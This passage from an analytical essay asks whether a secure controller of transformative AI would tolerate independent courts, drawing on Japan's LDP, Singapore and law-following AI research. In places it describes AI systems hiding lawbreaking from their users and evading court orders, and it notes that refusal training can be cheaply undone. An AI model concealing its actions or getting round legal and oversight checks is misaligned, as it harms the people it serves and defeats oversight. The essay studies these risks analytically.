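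In the invented insurance example, independent courts carry a premium of 10 for each term a ruler is in office and prevent 40 percent of the damage from losing power. The same formula gives the minimum damage that would make courts worth having as the risk of losing power shrinks.

| Chance of losing power in a term | Damage needed if courts prevent 40% | Damage needed if courts prevent 10% |
|---|---|---|
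| 20% | 100 | 400 |
| 5% | 475 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 2,475 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 24,975 | 99,900 |

For a controller with a one in a thousand risk of losing power, the loss would have to be about 250 times as bad as it is for a party with a 20 percent risk to make independent courts worth keeping as insurance. Expecting to rule for a long time does not change this. A controller with a 1 percent risk per term has an even chance of falling within 69 terms, but it has to accept the courts' limits on its power in every term until it falls.

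A ruler could wait until its power was threatened before accepting independent courts as protection, as Mexico's PRI arguably did in 1994. Waiting would be riskier for an AI controller. Even the LDP's defeat in 1993 came as a surprise, and a controller might lose command in an afternoon to a colleague who gained access to the system. Courts could protect the controller only if they already existed, so it would have to accept them while it saw little need for them.

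### What a fallen controller would lose

LDP politicians who lost power in 1993 kept their seats, went into opposition and were back in government within a year. An AI controller that lost power might also lose its wealth, its freedom or its life, and there might be no next election. Epperly and Zeng's measure of severity, which counts leaders who ended up in prison, in exile or dead, fits this case better than Japan's. If losing power would be bad enough, even a small risk of it could make independent courts worth having. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a secure controller would want obedient judges.

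There is a limit to how much a self-interested controller can lose by falling from power, but the chance of falling can keep shrinking. Past some point, the risk is too small for any personal loss to justify accepting the constraints of independent courts as protection. A controller who cared greatly about the world after their fall might consider the loss greater, but courts are better at protecting a defeated person than at preserving that person's plans.

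The more serious problem is that courts might not protect the loser at all. A Socialist government that wanted to persecute LDP leaders would have needed police, prosecutors and judges who had spent their careers under the LDP, and many of them might have resisted. Whoever took over an obedient AI workforce would control all of it at once. If the systems obeyed only the person in command, the obedience that had kept the previous controller secure would also make them ignore a court that tried to protect that controller. Courts would then prevent almost none of the damage, so they would not be worth having, however severe the damage was.

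### What the courts could block

Constitutional cases about election districts threatened the LDP's hold on office as well as its policies. A controller would have a similar but greater fear of a court that could order it to share its AI, open it to inspection or give it up.

Such a court would raise the chance of losing power, which the simple insurance calculation treats as fixed. Suppose a controller would lose 10,000 units of value if it lost power, and the risk is 0.1 percent, for an expected loss of 10. If independent courts raised the risk to 1 percent but prevented 40 percent of the damage, the expected loss would be 60. The controller would be worse off even before counting its losses from the policies the courts blocked.

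A secure controller of transformative AI might therefore imitate Singapore by providing reliable courts for business while giving judges no power over the command of its AI. The evidence from Singapore suggests that it could do this without putting pressure on individual judges.

Courts also uncover things that governments would like to hide. Tech Policy Press describes a lawsuit over grants that the US government canceled in 2025. The suit revealed that two young staff members from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had fed descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a grant to a whaling museum. Such a disclosure embarrasses a government that has to face voters, but it would matter much less to a controller that did not.

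Fast AI could also make courts easier for a ruler to tolerate. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter warn that government AI may act before a court has time to stop it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the possibility that people who want to challenge a law will face legal penalties before they can get to court. If judges' orders always come too late, a ruler loses little by leaving the judges free. They could then keep their tenure, pay and freedom to decide cases, and a rating of judicial independence might show no change.

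### Other ways to watch officials and keep promises

The LDP could learn of misbehaving officials from its local politicians instead of lawsuits. AI could detect them from inside the bureaucracy. *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025), describes how a president could use AI to read officials' messages and check their proposals against presidential preferences. DOGE had already used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about downsizing. Rozenshtein expects that a model trained on a president's speeches and orders could also produce a presidential "opinion" on matters the president had never considered, such as wetland permits or organic food labels.

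A controller with such tools would have little need for taxpayers to sue the tax office, but it would need some way to check the tools. *Law-Following AI* suggests that an AI henchman might hide its lawbreaking even from its user, so that the user could plausibly deny knowing about it. The paper also stresses that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably do what its users intend. A controller therefore has a reason for outside checks that the LDP lacked, since its AI workforce might be pursuing goals other than the controller's.

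This is not an argument for independent courts, however. A check on AI would have to be independent of the AI but could still answer to the controller, much as judges can answer to the cabinet but not to the bureaucracy. A trusted team of engineers might be enough, or a separate AI system that monitored the first.

The other use of courts is to make promises believable, but LDP leaders could rely on their reputation for that. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how far reputation would bind the United States if it acquired AI that let it dominate other countries. They think it probably would not be enough, because the gains from breaking a promise could be enormous and a dominant country might no longer care much what others thought of it. Making large sacrifices in advance to show good faith would not help either, because a government that planned to break its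 word later would make the same sacrifices.

If Patell and Guest are right, the LDP's substitute for courts would work badly for a secure controller. But a secure controller might also need to convince fewer people. While it was still building its AI, it would depend on investors, chip makers and engineers, who would all want their contracts enforced. Once AI did most of the work, it could do without many of them. Courts would therefore be most useful for backing the controller's promises before it became secure. This is an inference from what the LDP and the PAP needed, and neither party could ever do without business.

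A controller could instead build the promise into the AI. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that systems designed to follow the law could make contracts and treaties cheaper to enforce. Patell and Guest discuss AI that would refuse to help destroy another country even if its operator asked. They see several obstacles:

- Developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable.
- Outsiders would have trouble confirming that a country had no second, secret system without the restriction.
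- Anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse.
- A system that refuses might still help to build a successor that does not.

### Judges who need no postings

Japan's personnel system needed decades to work, because judges had to see what happened to colleagues and care about their own next posting. AI judges would not need any of this. In an experiment described in *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided cases that human judges had decided in earlier studies, and it followed precedent more accurately than they did. No country has yet replaced its judges with AI, according to *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026), though Chinese courts use AI to find relevant laws, draft decisions in simple cases and detect judges' procedural errors.

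A model that faithfully applied law and precedent would sometimes rule against whoever had installed it, but in Japan such models would have spared the government much of its trouble with the lower courts. A model judge in Sapporo in 1973 would probably have followed the Supreme Court's reasoning in Sunagawa and never held the Self-Defense Forces unconstitutional. When the Supreme Court reversed itself on strikes that year, every district court would have changed its position at once. Whoever controlled the Supreme Court, or the model's training, could have controlled the lower courts without punishing anyone. Haley and his opponents, who disagree about who directs the Secretariat, would instead be arguing about who trains the model.

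This would also weaken the link between long rule and control over judges. Postings work too slowly to help a short-lived government, but a government that could retrain AI judges would not have to wait. AI might therefore endanger courts even under insecure rulers, including the kind Popova studied, who want obedient judges because they are about to lose power. Researchers would also find this control harder to detect, because there would be no directory of postings to study and no resentful judges in provincial family courts to complain to the newspapers.

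Human judges could come under closer control as well. In *Intelligence v Independence*, Rozenberg reports that Victoria Sharp, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, fears managerial aims will take priority over the judiciary's constitutional role if courts buy and assess AI tools mainly to improve efficiency. The Secretariat, too, had ordinary managerial reasons for much of what it did. Ramseyer and Rasmusen spent years matching rulings to careers by hand, but a personnel office with modern software could follow every judge's rulings as they came out.

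### Would anyone carry out a court's order?

Some of Japan's justices doubted that politicians would obey them, and American courts have recently faced disobedience. Fortune (2026) reported violations of court orders in 31 lawsuits against the Trump administration, which eventually backed down in about a third. Those cases still involved human officials, any of whom might have refused to defy a judge. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces such officials, nobody will be left to refuse or delay an unlawful order.

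A court can order a controller to stop its AI from doing something, but as O'Keefe and colleagues explain in *Law-Following AI*, this changes little unless the AI itself follows court orders. An AI loyal only to its user would treat the order as one more risk to that user and look for a way around it. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter list as an open question whether developers can design government AI that automatically complies with courts.

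If AI can be made to obey judges, courts might become more powerful than any that exist today, because their orders would take effect without the cooperation of reluctant officials. For a ruler worried about losing power, such courts would be far better insurance than any available to the LDP. The AI would still obey judges after a successor took it over, so courts might prevent much of the damage the successor would otherwise do.

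However, the same design would bind the current controller from the first day. The more protection it offered after a loss of power, the more it would constrain the controller beforehand, including through the risk of an order to give up control. A controller might be tempted to keep a private way of switching off the AI's obedience, but a successor could find it and use it too. The insurance would be reliable only if nobody could cancel it, which is hard to arrange with software that people have to keep updating.

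### Rivals, heirs and foreign powers

A controlling group could split, as the LDP did in 1993, so its members might want a neutral judge to settle their disputes. The Japanese precedents are discouraging. Fear of their rivals did not lead the LDP's factions to seek more independent judges, and Ramseyer and Rosenbluth think rivalry among the oligarchs made independent courts less likely. With AI, a group could instead require several members to approve any major command, which would protect the members from one another but would not protect anyone else.

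A single controller also has to plan for succession. The LDP could replace its leader every few years without losing office, but one person's control must pass to someone else at death, and an heir strong enough to take over is also a possible rival. Patell and Guest discuss a similar problem for countries. Great power can change a leader's intentions, and a new leader may have different ones, so even a sincere promise is weak evidence of what will happen later. A controller who wanted to protect family members, or hold an heir to certain conditions, would have a reason to want AI that obeyed courts. The LDP as a party had no equivalent reason, so the Japanese case gives little guidance on how much this reason would matter.

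Other countries might threaten a controller who was entirely secure at home. Patell and Guest worry that governments that feared for their survival would attack before the new AI was ready. They also doubt that any country could gain a decisive advantage, because it would have to protect itself against devastating retaliation. A controller's chance of losing power might therefore be well above zero, but domestic courts would not help much against a foreign army. They might not reassure a foreign government either, because it would have to believe that the judges could stop their own country from using its most powerful weapon.

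### AI developers in late 2026

Nobody was close to being a secure controller in late 2026, when the lead among AI developers was changing hands within weeks. Companies may keep their strongest models to themselves, so outsiders cannot rule out a larger hidden lead. But even a company with the best model would be far from commanding an army or a civil service.

Companies that keep overtaking one another are more like the American parties than the LDP. Each could benefit from courts able to restrain whichever company was ahead, since it would probably be behind again soon. But by Ramseyer's reasoning, this works only if they expect the contest to continue. Patell and Guest mention that a small lead in AI could grow much larger, because better AI helps to develop the next generation. A company that believed this might see the next lead as the last one that mattered. It would then have the same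 reason to place less value on such courts as a party that expected the next election to be the last.
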